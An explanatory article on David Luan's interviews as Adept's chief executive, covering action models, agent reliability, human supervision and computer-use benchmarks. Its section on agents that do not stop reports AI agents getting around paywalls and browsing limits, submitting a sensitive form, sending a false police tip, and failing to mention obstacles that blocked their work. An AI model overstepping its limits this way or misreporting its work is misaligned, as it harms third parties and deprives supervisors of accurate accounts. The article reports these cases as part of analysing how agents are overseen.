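# David Luan's interviews as chief executive of Adept, 2022 to 2024

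## What was Adept, and where did Luan speak about it?

Adept was an American artificial intelligence company that set out to build software that operates other software. A person would type a request in ordinary English, and Adept's program would carry it out in the applications the person already used. David Luan co-founded the company in January 2022 and ran it as chief executive until 2024, when he and other Adept leaders joined Amazon, according to GeekWire. While at Adept, he made at least nine public appearances, mostly on podcasts, to explain what the company was doing and why.

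Luan studied applied mathematics and political science at Yale and started his first company, Dextro, in college. Dextro sold a service that recognised what was happening in live video. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, bought it and made Luan a director of AI. He then joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee. In March 2024, on *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, he recalled that two of the founders had asked him on his second or third day to manage the people who reported to them. According to *David Luan*, a short biography from Masters of Scale, he was OpenAI's vice-president of engineering from 2017 to 2020 and ran its language, supercomputing, reinforcement learning, safety and policy teams. He helped write the paper on GPT-2, an early language model, and demonstrated the model to Microsoft's leaders at the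 last meeting before Microsoft invested. He then spent about a year at Google, where he led the work on large language models and co-led the research group Google Brain. Google Brain allocated its chips through tradable credits, so anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up theirs. Luan thought this was why OpenAI had got to GPT-3 first.

### The company

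Adept launched publicly in 2022 with nine people and $65 million from its first large funding round, co-led by the venture capital firms Greylock and Addition. Greylock's *A human centric path to AGI*, which explained the investment, names three co-founders: Luan, Ashish Vaswani as chief scientist and Niki Parmar as chief technology officer. Vaswani and Parmar had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since. Luan also called Erich Elsen, a specialist in programming graphics chips, a co-founder, and GeekWire wrote in 2026 that there were five.

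A host of Latent Space put Adept's total funding at $420 million, including a second round of $350 million, but had probably rounded up, since the two known rounds come to $415 million. The notes to a June 2024 episode of 20VC, *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But Models Are Commoditising*, give the total as "over $400M" and list Nvidia, ServiceNow and Workday among the backers. ServiceNow and Workday sell the kind of office software that Adept wanted to operate.

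Luan stated Adept's aim most plainly in March 2024. He started to say that Adept wanted an agent "that can do", then corrected himself to "that can basically help humans do anything a human does on a computer". He used nearly the same words to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human ability, as a model that can do anything a person can do on a computer. His definition is narrower than most because it leaves out all physical work, and he liked it partly because it seemed tractable.

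Descriptions of Adept's business changed more than its aim did. Greylock introduced Adept in 2022 as a research and product lab. Two years later Luan told Latent Space, "We're actually an enterprise company." Adept had released some models openly, but it did not sell models or APIs to developers or seek individual users. Its customers, which he did not name, ranged from start-ups with several thousand staff to Fortune 500 corporations, and they gave it long, repetitive jobs that their employees did every day. Luan called Adept the least understood company in its field, partly because it had kept quiet.

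### The vocabulary, with an expense report

Greylock said that Adept would take on jobs such as filing expense reports. An employee back from a trip might have receipts in an inbox, charges on a card statement and an empty form in the company's finance program. Filing the report might take twenty steps, including opening an email, reading the amount, choosing a cost code, attaching the receipt and sending the report to a manager. A sequence of steps like this, often across several programs, is called a workflow.

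A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. In 2022, GPT-3, one such model, could have written a note to go with the expense report but could not have filed it. Luan made this point at a Greylock event that September, in a conversation that Saam Motamedi published as *Words into Action* (2022). He said such models "kind of just pretend like they're doing something" when asked to act in the real world. An action model is trained to produce the clicks and keystrokes that carry out a task, as well as text. If the finance program has an API, an interface through which other software can give it commands directly, an agent can post the expense without reading the screen. Otherwise, the agent has to find the right box and type in it, as the employee would.

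Luan complained that by March 2024 people were applying the word "agent" to chatbots and to anything that made a single call to another program. He defined an agent as something that takes a goal and gets a whole workflow done correctly, in as few steps as possible. (The published transcript has "end step workflow", almost certainly a mishearing of "n-step".) By this standard, a program that fills in twenty fields and gets one wrong has failed.

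Reliability, in this sense, is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole workflow correctly, and it falls quickly as workflows get longer. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and one mistake does not make another more likely, it will finish a twenty-step report correctly with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one report in three will be wrong. To get 99 reports in 100 right, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95 per cent of the time. Luan also often talked about the level of abstraction, which is how broad an instruction a person can give the agent. "Click Submit" is a low-level instruction, "File my expenses for the Chicago trip" is higher, and "keep the team inside its travel budget this year" is higher still. Broader instructions generally require more steps, which give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

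There are two main ways to teach a model the job. Behavioural cloning trains it to imitate recordings of people filing reports. Reinforcement learning lets it try for itself, perhaps in a practice copy of the finance program, and rewards it when the finished report is correct.

Augmentation means designing the system to work with and under a person instead of replacing them. Here the employee would check the finished report and fix a wrong cost code. If Adept then trained on that correction, the next version would make fewer such mistakes, more employees would use it, and their corrections would improve it again. People in the industry call this loop a data flywheel. Luan had come from two frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models.

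### The appearances

The earliest interview appeared in print, when Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, spoke to Luan, Vaswani and Parmar for his newsletter of 5 July 2022. *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022) presents Adept as one of several new companies building digital assistants for business. Luan described the product as a teammate that users could give almost any task. Kahn also described a demonstration that Adept had put online, in which a user asked for the population of every country, then for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries. When the user complained that the horizontal axis was still hard to read, the software tilted the labels without being told how to fix the problem. Parmar expected to have a first product with customers within months.

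The Greylock conversation came next, at a day-long summit called Intelligent Future. The transcript is dated 20 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Motamedi, a partner at the firm, interviewed Luan together with Percy Liang, a computer scientist who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They discussed the state of large models, where new training data would come from, and whether a young company should train its own model or rent someone else's. Liang was more cautious than Luan, saying that researchers had tried many ways of making these models reliable but "there's still something deeper missing".

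Luan spoke with Deep Nishar of General Catalyst, most likely in 2023, after the firm had led the $350 million round. They discussed his path as a founder and which companies would make money from AI. The interview aggregator CEO Interviews lists the conversation as *David Luan*. On 29 November 2023, the investor and podcaster Jason Calacanis interviewed him for the This Week in Startups episode *Exploring AI's Pace of Evolution, AGI's Future, and Data Dominance*. In 38 minutes they covered his years at OpenAI, the origins of the image generator DALL-E and the search for new training data, and Luan demonstrated Adept's tool for building workflows.

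Five more appearances date from 2024, though not all of the dates are certain. Luan appeared in two episodes of practical advice on the business podcast Masters of Scale, one on building and using AI ethically and the other on running experiments. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li were also in both. The episodes are undated, but a related clip advertises an event on Thursday 29 February, so they are probably from early 2024. Luan also joined Bryan Catanzaro, a research executive at Nvidia, on a panel in 2024 about models that handle images as well as text, and whether such models could lead to AGI.

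The Latent Space episode dates from March 2024, the week of Nvidia's annual developer conference. Its hosts, Alessio Fanelli and the writer known as Swyx, interviewed Luan for about forty minutes. They spent much of that time on OpenAI and Google, and the rest on what Adept was, how agents should work with software, and what the company had learned from its customers. On 15 May, Greymatter's *Product-Led AI* (2024) carried a half-hour conversation between Luan and Seth Rosenberg, mostly about why Luan thought a start-up with a product was a faster route to AGI than a research post. The 20VC interview in June covered the economics of foundation models, Nvidia's position and the market for agents. Luan moved to Amazon soon afterwards.

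Searches found no episode of No Priors, the AI podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, with Luan as a guest while he was at Adept. A nearly complete catalogue of the show from February 2023 to spring 2025 also lists none.

### The interviews as evidence

Luan spoke as the head of a company that needed money, staff and customers, often to people with a stake in its success. In four of his nine appearances, the host or a fellow speaker worked for an investor in Adept. Motamedi had signed Greylock's investment statement before he interviewed Luan on stage, and he told the audience about the relationship. Rosenberg was a partner at Greylock. Nishar's firm had just led Adept's largest funding round, and Catanzaro's employer owned shares in the company. Masters of Scale had a looser tie to an investor, since its best-known host, Reid Hoffman, was also a Greylock partner and had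 helped to host the 2022 summit.

The hosts of Latent Space were more willing to challenge Luan. Fanelli, a venture capitalist himself, told him that some investors saw that Adept had needed $400 million to build agents and preferred to back something easier. Luan also had his own aims for the interview. When Swyx asked why Adept had become less secretive, he said he wanted the public to have the right idea of an agent and wanted people to think of Adept when they considered their next job. He also announced that the company was "completely sold out for Q1", meaning it could not take on more customers that quarter. He did not say how many customers it had, and a company with a small support team could reach capacity with only five large ones.

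The interviews are good evidence of what Luan believed, or was ready to say in public, on a given date. The Greylock and Latent Space transcripts are the best sources for his exact words, although the Latent Space one garbles some of them. Remarks that did not help him sell anything deserve extra weight. In 2022 he told a room of founders that large models "love to be massive hallucination engines", and in 2024 he volunteered that Adept had not used its best data to train the models it gave away. His stories about OpenAI are first-hand but several years old, and he admitted he could not remember whether he had arrived before or after the first GPT.

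The interviews are much weaker evidence of how well Adept's product worked. Luan told Latent Space that the company judged itself by tests made from jobs its customers wanted done, including some its agent could not yet do at all, rather than by academic benchmarks. This is a sensible way to build a product, and he offered it as a reason to work there, but it meant that nobody outside Adept and its customers could run the tests.

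## How did Luan think a model would learn to use a computer?

When Luan said in 2022 that language models only pretend to act, he also explained why. He told Motamedi that such a model has no "first class sense of what actions are" and has not learned which actions a computer makes available. It can write that it has ordered a pizza, because people often write such things, but it is not connected to an order form. Luan proposed a foundation model of "all of the actions that people take on a computer". GPT-3 had learned language by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The new model would learn to predict what a person does next on a computer, and Luan expected it to turn a plain request into a task of any complexity.

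The plan fitted his definition of AGI as a model that can do anything a person can do on a computer. In March 2024 he told Latent Space that he disliked definitions based on replacing people. He thought even a familiar definition, AI that outperforms humans at economically valuable tasks, contained an unstated assumption about the role people would have. He also liked that his own definition came with an environment, the computer, where a model can practise.

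However, a model could meet this definition after months of special training on each program, which few people would call general intelligence. Luan addressed this in February 2025, when he was running a research lab at Amazon. He said on Redpoint's podcast *Unsupervised Learning* that the model should also be able to learn a new task as fast as a human generalist can.

Luan's best-known forecast of AGI is poorly documented. According to an automated summary of his This Week in Startups interview of 29 November 2023, he said that AGI able to manage and prioritise work tasks might be one to two years away, but that people might take longer to trust its recommendations. Searches found no transcript, and the episode page lists only topics and timestamps, so the wording may not be Luan's and the summary may omit a condition. The forecast period, as summarised, ended in November 2025. Luan evidently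 did not think AGI had arrived by February 2025, when he told Redpoint it was "really not super far away".

### ACT-1 and the house in Houston

Adept showed its first action model on 14 September 2022. The name, ACT-1, was short for Action Transformer. As the company explained in Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the model worked through an extension to the Chrome browser, in a loop:

1. The user typed an instruction in ordinary English.
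2. The extension converted the visible part of the web page into a custom "rendering", a representation that Adept had designed to work across different websites.
3. The model chose an element on the page, such as a button or a text box, and clicked, typed or scrolled.
4. The page changed, the extension made a new rendering, and the model chose again.

In the best-known video, someone asked ACT-1 for a house in Houston that would suit a family of four on a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 went to the property site Redfin and changed the search settings until a matching house appeared, according to Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022). It clicked on parts of the page and typed in a search, according to a news report reposted on cur.at. Property sites filter by things like price and number of bedrooms, so ACT-1 had to translate "works for a family of 4" into search settings. It then had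 to act on each new page as it appeared, which a chatbot of the time could not do.

The video is much weaker evidence that ACT-1 worked reliably. Adept sped it up and published no success rate, so a viewer could not tell whether the model had succeeded on the first attempt or the tenth. Mistakes also mattered little in this task, because a wrong filter on a property search does no harm and the user can see it at once. In 2024, Luan remembered the request as one to buy a house, but ACT-1 had only searched for one.

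Other clips showed ACT-1 working in Salesforce, where one sentence replaced ten or more clicks, and in a spreadsheet. In another, it corrected a mistake after a single piece of feedback. The clips suggest that the same model could handle several different programs, though Adept had picked the examples. In 2024, Luan made the fairly modest claim that ACT-1 had answered the question of whether one could teach a large model to operate a computer at all.

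### Imitation and practice

Luan had led engineering at OpenAI when it used reinforcement learning to train agents to play the video game Dota 2. He thought that work had framed the problem correctly, because it gave an agent a goal and a reward to maximise, which an ordinary language model does not have. But he thought starting from nothing was a terrible way to solve it quickly. An agent that begins with random moves would have to discover what words, dates and forms are before it could learn to file an expense report.

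Luan recalled debating a Berkeley professor who believed that building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had used to produce human intelligence. Luan replied that there was "a giant shortcut, which is you can behavioral clone everything humans already know". Language models had already done this with text, and he expected later models to do it with images, sound and anything else people could record.

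Luan told the Greylock audience in 2022 that imitation alone would not take a model much beyond its examples. Better training mostly made a model match its training data more closely, he said, and to discover anything new it would need to gather information and try things out. He also expected text to stop giving any lab an advantage, because within a couple of years everyone would have a similar amount from the web, give or take 20 per cent in quality.

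By March 2024 he had developed this into two routes to more capable models. One was to use computation to generate data, through search, reinforcement learning or self-play. For instance, a model's successful attempts at a task can serve as new training examples. The other was to collect demonstrations from highly skilled people. Luan thought it would be hard to move at full speed towards AGI "without actually solving a bit of both". Adept was already working on the first route. In its January 2024 post on the Fuyu-Heavy model, it listed self-play, search and reward modelling (training a model to judge results) among its current research (Adept, 2024).

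In February 2025, after leaving Adept, Luan was blunter about the limits of imitation. He said the company had learned early on that language models without the newer reinforcement learning were behavioural cloners, which tended to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. This is to be expected because skilled clerks make few mistakes, so recordings of their work contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose a cloned model gets 2 per cent of its steps wrong in a twenty-step report. If it recovers after every mistake, it will make 0.4 wrong moves per report on average. If its first mistake leads to an unfamiliar screen and every later step fails too, the average rises to about 3.7. Practice helps because the model encounters the results of its own errors and can learn to correct them.

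This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. In March 2024 Luan had said that language models had "solved behavioral cloning", and he had been confident that the same approach would work for robots once engineers had also worked out how to teach them new problems. In 2025 he still wanted demonstrations to teach a model the basics of a task, and human judgement to show it what good work looked like when the answer was fuzzy. He now expected most of the training in between to be reinforcement learning. He said he had held this view of how to train models since 2020, and the Greylock transcript supports him back to 2022, at least in outline.

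### Why use the screen?

Adept was interested in the screen even though an API is usually quicker and less error-prone than a mouse pointer. Luan told Latent Space that if you listed the things you wanted to do on a computer and kept only those with an API for every step, you would be left with "pretty close to zero". He gave no count, but his claim is plausible for long workflows, because an agent needs the screen if even one step lacks an API. If nine steps in ten had an API, and the gaps fell at random, only about 12 per cent of twenty-step workflows would have one for every step.

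His other reason was that people work through screens, so an agent that does the same can learn from recordings of them. An agent that relies on a custom API for each step has no such recordings to learn from.

Luan compared this to the case for humanoid robots. With unlimited time, engineers could build a different machine for every job, but a human-shaped robot can work in buildings that already exist. The comparison also shows a drawback of the approach, since a specialised machine usually does its own job better. Luan did not deny this, and he wanted Adept's agent to call APIs as well, which he described as the easy part. Latent Space's written introduction to the interview has a section headed "No APIs", which goes further than anything he said.

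Luan compared agents in 2024 to Windows 3.1, the early-1990s system that ran on top of the text commands of DOS. People first started DOS and then opened Windows from it, until the graphical layer became the normal way to use the computer. He expected agents to begin similarly, by controlling existing screens and APIs, and then become the layer that people used by default. Much of the software underneath would become a store of records that only specialists opened.

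Adept's public tools also relied on code. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* describes a scripting language for building workflows in the browser. A user could write a script that sent the model a question about the screen, stored the answer and used an "if" statement to decide what happened next. The user therefore planned part of the job in advance, whereas ACT-1 had worked from a single sentence. Adept was still promoting the language in August 2024.

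Luan also said that a fair share of the agent's failures had little to do with the model's intelligence. Sometimes the controls were so unreliable that a person using them would have failed too. Adept had to fix many of these problems before a better model could help.

### Fuyu

An agent that works from the screen has to be able to read it. Luan said that when Adept started on this problem, no available model that took both images and text was good enough. Adept therefore built its own and released a small version, Fuyu-8B, on 17 October 2023.

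Most models of this kind use a pretrained image encoder to turn a picture into numbers, which a language model then processes. Many encoders accept only certain image sizes, so a large screenshot may have to shrink until its small print blurs. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes a system with no separate encoder, which cuts the image into patches and feeds each one almost directly into the language model. If *x* is the list of pixel values in a patch, the model multiplies it by a learned matrix *W*. The result, *h* = *Wx*, is a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a word. The patches go in row by row, so a bigger screenshot makes a longer sequence, and a special marker at the end of each row shows the shape of the picture.

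The simpler design did worse on some tests. On VQAv2, which asks questions about photographs, Adept reported 74.2 for Fuyu-8B, against 80 for LLaVA 1.5 and 79.5 for Qwen-VL, two somewhat larger models. Fuyu-8B scored higher than Qwen-VL on AI2D, which uses diagrams, by 64.5 to 62.3. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) credits the design with preserving all the information in the original image, but notes that Fuyu scored well below the best models of its size.

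Google researchers tested the same idea for *PaliGemma* (2024), partly because Adept had published no training details. When they removed the image encoder from their own model, it performed significantly worse, but it kept improving with more training, which they found promising. The comparison put the simpler design at a disadvantage, because Google had already trained the encoder on 40 billion pairs of images and text and trained the version without one on at most a billion. Other developers have since adopted the approach. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) list several models without a separate encoder, including Google's Gemma 4, which processes both images and sound this way.

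Luan put at least as much weight on the training data. He complained that academic researchers had trained most such models on "cat and dog photos" when the economic value lay in office work. Adept had spent a lot of time collecting charts, tables, invoices, receipts, PDFs and pictures of software interfaces. It kept that collection out of the public Fuyu models, so outsiders who tested Fuyu-8B could judge the design but learn very little about the data.

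In January 2024 Adept announced a much larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, and called it the third most capable multimodal model in the world, behind GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra. These are the scores that Adept reported on tests involving images:

| Test | Material | Fuyu-Heavy | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level problems with images | 48.3 | 47.9 | 59.4 |
| VQAv2 | Photographs | 76.2 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
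| AI2D | Diagrams | 81.2 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| ChartQA | Charts and plots | 75.4 | 74.1 | 80.8 |

The result on diagrams is impressive for a start-up, and it fits Luan's argument about training on office material. The lead over Gemini Pro on MMMU, which Adept put first in its announcement, is only 0.4 points, or about four questions if Adept used the usual set of 900. More importantly for Luan's plan, the model only had to answer questions about pictures in these tests and never had to operate a program. Adept did post a video of Fuyu-Heavy interpreting an interface, and said the model would soon run its enterprise product, but the announcement included no score for completing tasks on a computer.

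### What later agents can do

OSWorld, a test of how well agents operate a real desktop, comes closer to Luan's definition of AGI. Its 369 tasks involve files, spreadsheets, settings and creative programs, and gentic.news gives the human score on the current version as 72.4 per cent. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 per cent in August 2026 using only the graphical interface. It did not write code to act or read the text descriptions that many programs provide for screen readers. The highest score on the full leaderboard, which also includes systems allowed to do those things, was 90.2 per cent. Luan was right that a general model could learn to work through the screen, and code and text descriptions add a few points at most on these tasks.

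But the tasks are short, taking an agent fewer than 30 steps on average, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder version averaging more than 250. Most of the new tasks also require the agent to carry information between at least two programs or services. In July 2026 the start-up Steelman Labs put the best completion rate on this version at 20.6 per cent in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). That was eight months after the latest date in the forecast attributed to Luan, so AGI by his definition had not arrived on time.

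Scores rose quickly after that. According to Steel.dev, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 per cent of the tasks in full and scored 77.9 per cent with partial credit, although Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Only the lower figure fits Luan's definition of an agent. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 72.6 per cent with partial credit, at about 40 minutes a task. The previous model had scored 65.7 per cent and taken about 75 minutes.

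OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra included apartment hunting, four years after ACT-1 had searched for a house. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could fill in forms and move around web pages "often at superhuman speed", and Fortune (2026) reported that he called it the start of AGI. OpenAI credited Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The first two are broadly the combination Luan had recommended, though OpenAI did not say how much each contributed to computer use.

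Agents still struggle with clicking. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to find out where agents went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on this measure, compared with 83.4 per cent on OSWorld, and click errors were among the main failures across models. Steelman Labs argues that agents mostly work around the interface, which takes a lot of computation. It thinks larger models and more tokens are a dead end, which is hard to reconcile with the gains since July. It also says that many early benchmarks gave agents a tidy text version of the page and a short list of possible actions, so high scores on them were a poor guide to how agents would handle ordinary software. This criticism applies to ACT-1 as well.

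## Why did Luan want people to supervise the agent at work?

Luan told Latent Space in March 2024 that he wanted people to supervise Adept's agent because it still made mistakes, and large companies could not accept many of them. He also said that the agent would learn best from the people who caught those mistakes.

### Sixty per cent and the truck

Other developers followed ACT-1 with agent demonstrations of their own. Luan found many of them really cool, but said that anyone who tried them soon realised "they work 60% of the time". Adept's customers needed reliability "in the nines", meaning 99 per cent or better. One customer's workflow ended with a real truck going somewhere. If the agent got that right only 60 per cent of the time, Luan said, it would waste money and leave "poor truck drivers going places".

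An agent can fail this often while getting nearly every click right. If it gets each step right 97.5 per cent of the time, it will complete a workflow of 20 independent steps about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.975²⁰ is about 0.60. To complete the workflow 99 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time, which means cutting its errors from one step in 40 to about one in 2,000. Someone who watched the 97.5 per cent agent make ten clicks would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

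Demonstrations also tend to use easy requests. Debnath, in an IEEE Computer Society interview about why agents fail after launch, contrasts a demo request for a meeting at 3 p.m. with a real request for a meeting some time next week but not on Tuesday. For the real one, the agent has to compare calendars and work out time zones, so its success rate in the demo will overstate its success rate in the office. Customers seem to have shared Luan's priorities. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm CB Insights found reliability was the top concern among customers using agents, raised by nearly half of them.

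Luan had been less strict about reliability in 2022. He told Motamedi that it was easy to get a large model to "a hand-wavy 80% quality" on many tasks, that this was enough for some of them, and that people could sometimes supply the rest. He advised founders to start with such tasks. By 2024 he said Adept had put reliability above everything else. The two positions are compatible if a person makes up the difference between what the agent can do and what the customer needs. For example, an agent at 80 per cent quality can draft expense reports if someone checks them, but it should not dispatch trucks unsupervised.

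Luan did not say explicitly why he preferred large companies to individual users, but the economic reasons are fairly clear. A company that runs the same workflow hundreds of times a day can justify the effort of adapting an agent to it, and supplies plenty of examples. Adapting the agent took considerable effort because companies did the same job in different ways and the model needed guardrails for each.

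### Broader instructions at the same reliability

Luan described Adept's "critical path" as building agents that could take higher-level instructions over time while "keeping an insanely high reliability standard". Reliability is harder to maintain over longer tasks because, when errors are rare, the chance that a run fails is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the chance of an error at each step. An agent that completes a 20-step workflow 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step workflow only about 95 per cent of the time. To complete the longer workflow 99 per cent of the time, it has to make a fifth as many errors per step.

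Luan expected customers to help improve the agent. Their employees would ask it to do jobs slightly beyond its ability, and Adept would turn those jobs into tests and train the model until it passed. The employees would also show the agent how to divide a job into parts. In 2022 Luan had said he wanted to learn "how humans break down really complicated problems", which he thought went well beyond the sequences of actions found on the internet. A help page may explain how to file an expense report, but probably not how a finance clerk splits a hotel bill between two departments.

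Swyx suggested that making an agent less general was an easier way to make it reliable. A program that handles one company's invoices in one fixed order has few chances to go wrong. Luan agreed that there was "definitely a trade-off" at the Pareto frontier, the point at which any gain in reliability reduces generality. But he thought many developers had not reached that point and could still improve both. His solution was to set up the problem so that each new use case required only more data, not a new list of permitted steps. He admitted that a model trained this way might fit its customers' particular jobs too closely. When Swyx asked whether Adept fine-tuned a separate version for each customer, Luan apparently declined to say. A collection of specialised versions would be much weaker evidence of progress towards a general agent than a single model would.

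Luan wanted agents to learn from users from the start, and he saw self-driving cars as a warning. He liked the industry's scale of levels, which runs from driver assistance to cars that need no driver, but said Adept's "number one goal is for agents not to look like self-driving". Car developers had struggled for years to reach a couple of big milestones. A drive down Highway 101 on a sunny day had once been a striking demo, but by 2024 it no longer proved anything. When Swyx said the Waymo cars all over San Francisco were perhaps the most real agents in existence, Luan agreed but said they had taken a long time to arrive.

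Unlike a car on a freeway, an office agent that gets stuck can safely stop halfway through a form and wait for help, so even a fairly weak agent can be useful under supervision. But in February 2025, after leaving Adept, Luan told Redpoint that the whole field was still "missing that last chunk" and again compared it to self-driving. He expected a shorter wait this time because developers now had the right tools.

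### The worker as supervisor

Fanelli had been describing "services as software", in which a company buys finished work from a program instead of buying a tool for its staff. He asked whether the truck simply showed up or whether people checked the agent's work along the way. Luan objected to the idea of services as software and did not say who, if anyone, approved the truck.

In Luan's experience, the people who did the job were the most excited about Adept, because they could stop doing the dull parts by hand and supervise the agent instead. An employee who used to file expense reports one at a time could start several at once, open any of them to see what the agent had done, and finish those that had failed. Luan said these employees worked on harder problems and got much more done. People probably do like handing over dull work, but he gave no survey or figures, and employees may sound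 more enthusiastic than they are when they talk to the maker of a tool their employer has bought.

Luan also said that Adept would always be an "augmentation company", partly on principle and partly because he thought it was good for the technology. A company that sells help for workers can take on tasks that are "a little too hard" for its model, since a person is there to answer questions and correct mistakes. Those corrections show exactly what the model cannot yet do. The company would learn less if it promised to run jobs unsupervised, because it would have to choose ones its model can already do well. Luan concluded that augmentation would force Adept to improve its model faster.

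Supervision produces useful corrections only within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. If the tasks are too easy, the employee has nothing to correct, and if they are too hard, the employee does the whole job and the agent's attempt is a waste of time. The employee also has to make the correction where Adept can record it. If someone gives up on the agent and finishes the report in another window, Adept learns only that the agent failed. Luan gave this problem as a reason for designing the product and the model together, because the product's design determines what feedback it collects.

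In 2022, Percy Liang told Motamedi that most tests measured how well a model worked alone, although many products had a person in the loop. A model that people supervise might need to be easier to understand as well as accurate, and Liang said researchers did not yet have a good measure of this. A score for unaided work would therefore not fully show how well Adept's agent and an employee worked together.

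Fanelli offered a counterexample to the idea that workers would be happy to supervise agents. He knew of a company that sold agents to do security analysts' work because employers could not find enough analysts. An agent that fills a vacancy may have no experienced worker to supervise it. Luan did not address this point, but he seems to have kept his view, since the show notes for his 20VC interview that June list his disagreement with the idea of "selling the work" instead of the tool.

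### When the agent does not stop

The people supervising the agent needed to know which jobs to look at. Luan said that an agent, unlike a model writing text, often fails in an obvious way. When it failed, "a good chunk of the time" it got stuck rather than producing a wrong result, and "the agent knows it". The employee could then take over.

The difference this makes grows as the agent improves. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to file an expense report by hand and two minutes to check a finished one. A hundred reports would take 1,000 minutes without the agent. With the agent, the employee would spend this many minutes on them:

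| Agent's reliability | Every failed run stops visibly | Every failed run looks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 400 | 600 |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 210 |

In the last column the employee has to check all hundred reports, even if only one is wrong. Hidden failures increase the work by half with the weaker agent and 21-fold with the better one. With the better agent, an employee who has just checked 60 correct reports may also not look closely at the next.

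Luan's examples show that he knew an agent could fail without stopping. One was a truck driver making a pointless trip, which would not happen if a failed agent always stopped, because the truck would never leave. In February 2025 he told Redpoint that nobody would keep using an agent that deleted a third of their entries in QuickBooks, an accounting program, one time in seven. An agent could delete those entries and still report that it had finished. He said developers had to teach a model to predict the consequences of its actions, including that "the delete button is probably dangerous".

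More recent agents sometimes carry on when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases, most of which involved Claude, its AI model, getting around a restriction. Claude reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that in July one Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Nobody detected and reported this for about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

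Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, though it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases show that an agent can fail without handing the job back, but not how often agents behave this way, because Anthropic picked cases where something went wrong.

OpenAI found a subtler problem in November 2026. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent that could not find a hotel receipt might file the expense report anyway and let the employee assume it was complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,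 substantially reduced the omissions.

Luan may well have been right about Adept's agent in 2024. An agent that cannot find a button and has no other way to continue will get stuck, but a more capable agent has more ways to continue, including some that nobody wants it to use. Its supervisor therefore needs to check some of the jobs that appear to have gone well, and needs an independent record of what the agent did. Adept's product let employees inspect the agent's steps, but this is useful only if they know when to look.

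### Could the agent do without a supervisor?

Each correction in Luan's data flywheel teaches the agent to handle a case that it used to hand back to a person. If the flywheel works, each job needs less supervision over time. Luan said the person would then move on to broader and harder work. In 2022 he compared Adept to a synthesizer, which gives musicians a new instrument without replacing them. In 2024 he said jobs would shift from carrying out tasks to "core liberal arts skills of what should I be doing and why".

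That could happen, but only if the company has enough harder work and the employee can do it. In the example above, a 60 per cent agent whose failures are all visible cuts the employee's time from 1,000 minutes to 400, so four people could do the work of ten. Whether the other six keep their jobs depends on whether the company wants more work done. Luan described robots in warehouses as "a more zero sum job replacement play" and was less excited about them, but he did not explain why office work would be different. A company may do more research if research becomes cheaper, but cheaper invoice processing, which Luan named in 2025 as one of Adept's early uses, does not give it more invoices to process.

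His dislike of definitions of AGI based on replacing people does not settle the question either. He said he disliked them because he did not think AGI would happen that way, which is a prediction about how people will use it. His own definition, based on what people do on computers, also covers supervising an agent. Adept's own scale of abstraction was consistent with this. Latent Space reported that the company had presented the scale at a summit in 2023, with an "AI Employee" at the top and "AI enabled employees" as the way to get there. According to an automated summary from This Week in Startups, Luan predicted in November 2023 that within five years agents might act like a chief of staff, suggesting actions to executives and managing their focus. Such an agent would help decide what to do and why.

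After leaving Adept, Luan spoke of the need for human help more as a problem to solve. He told Redpoint in February 2025 that the agents then on sale needed "lots of interventions" and that businesses did not yet trust them "in a fire-and-forget way". He was waiting for a training method that could take any task and, some days later, produce an agent that did it perfectly. By then he expected much of the teaching he had assigned to the supervisor in 2024 to happen through reinforcement learning, and the rest did not have to come from a customer's employees.

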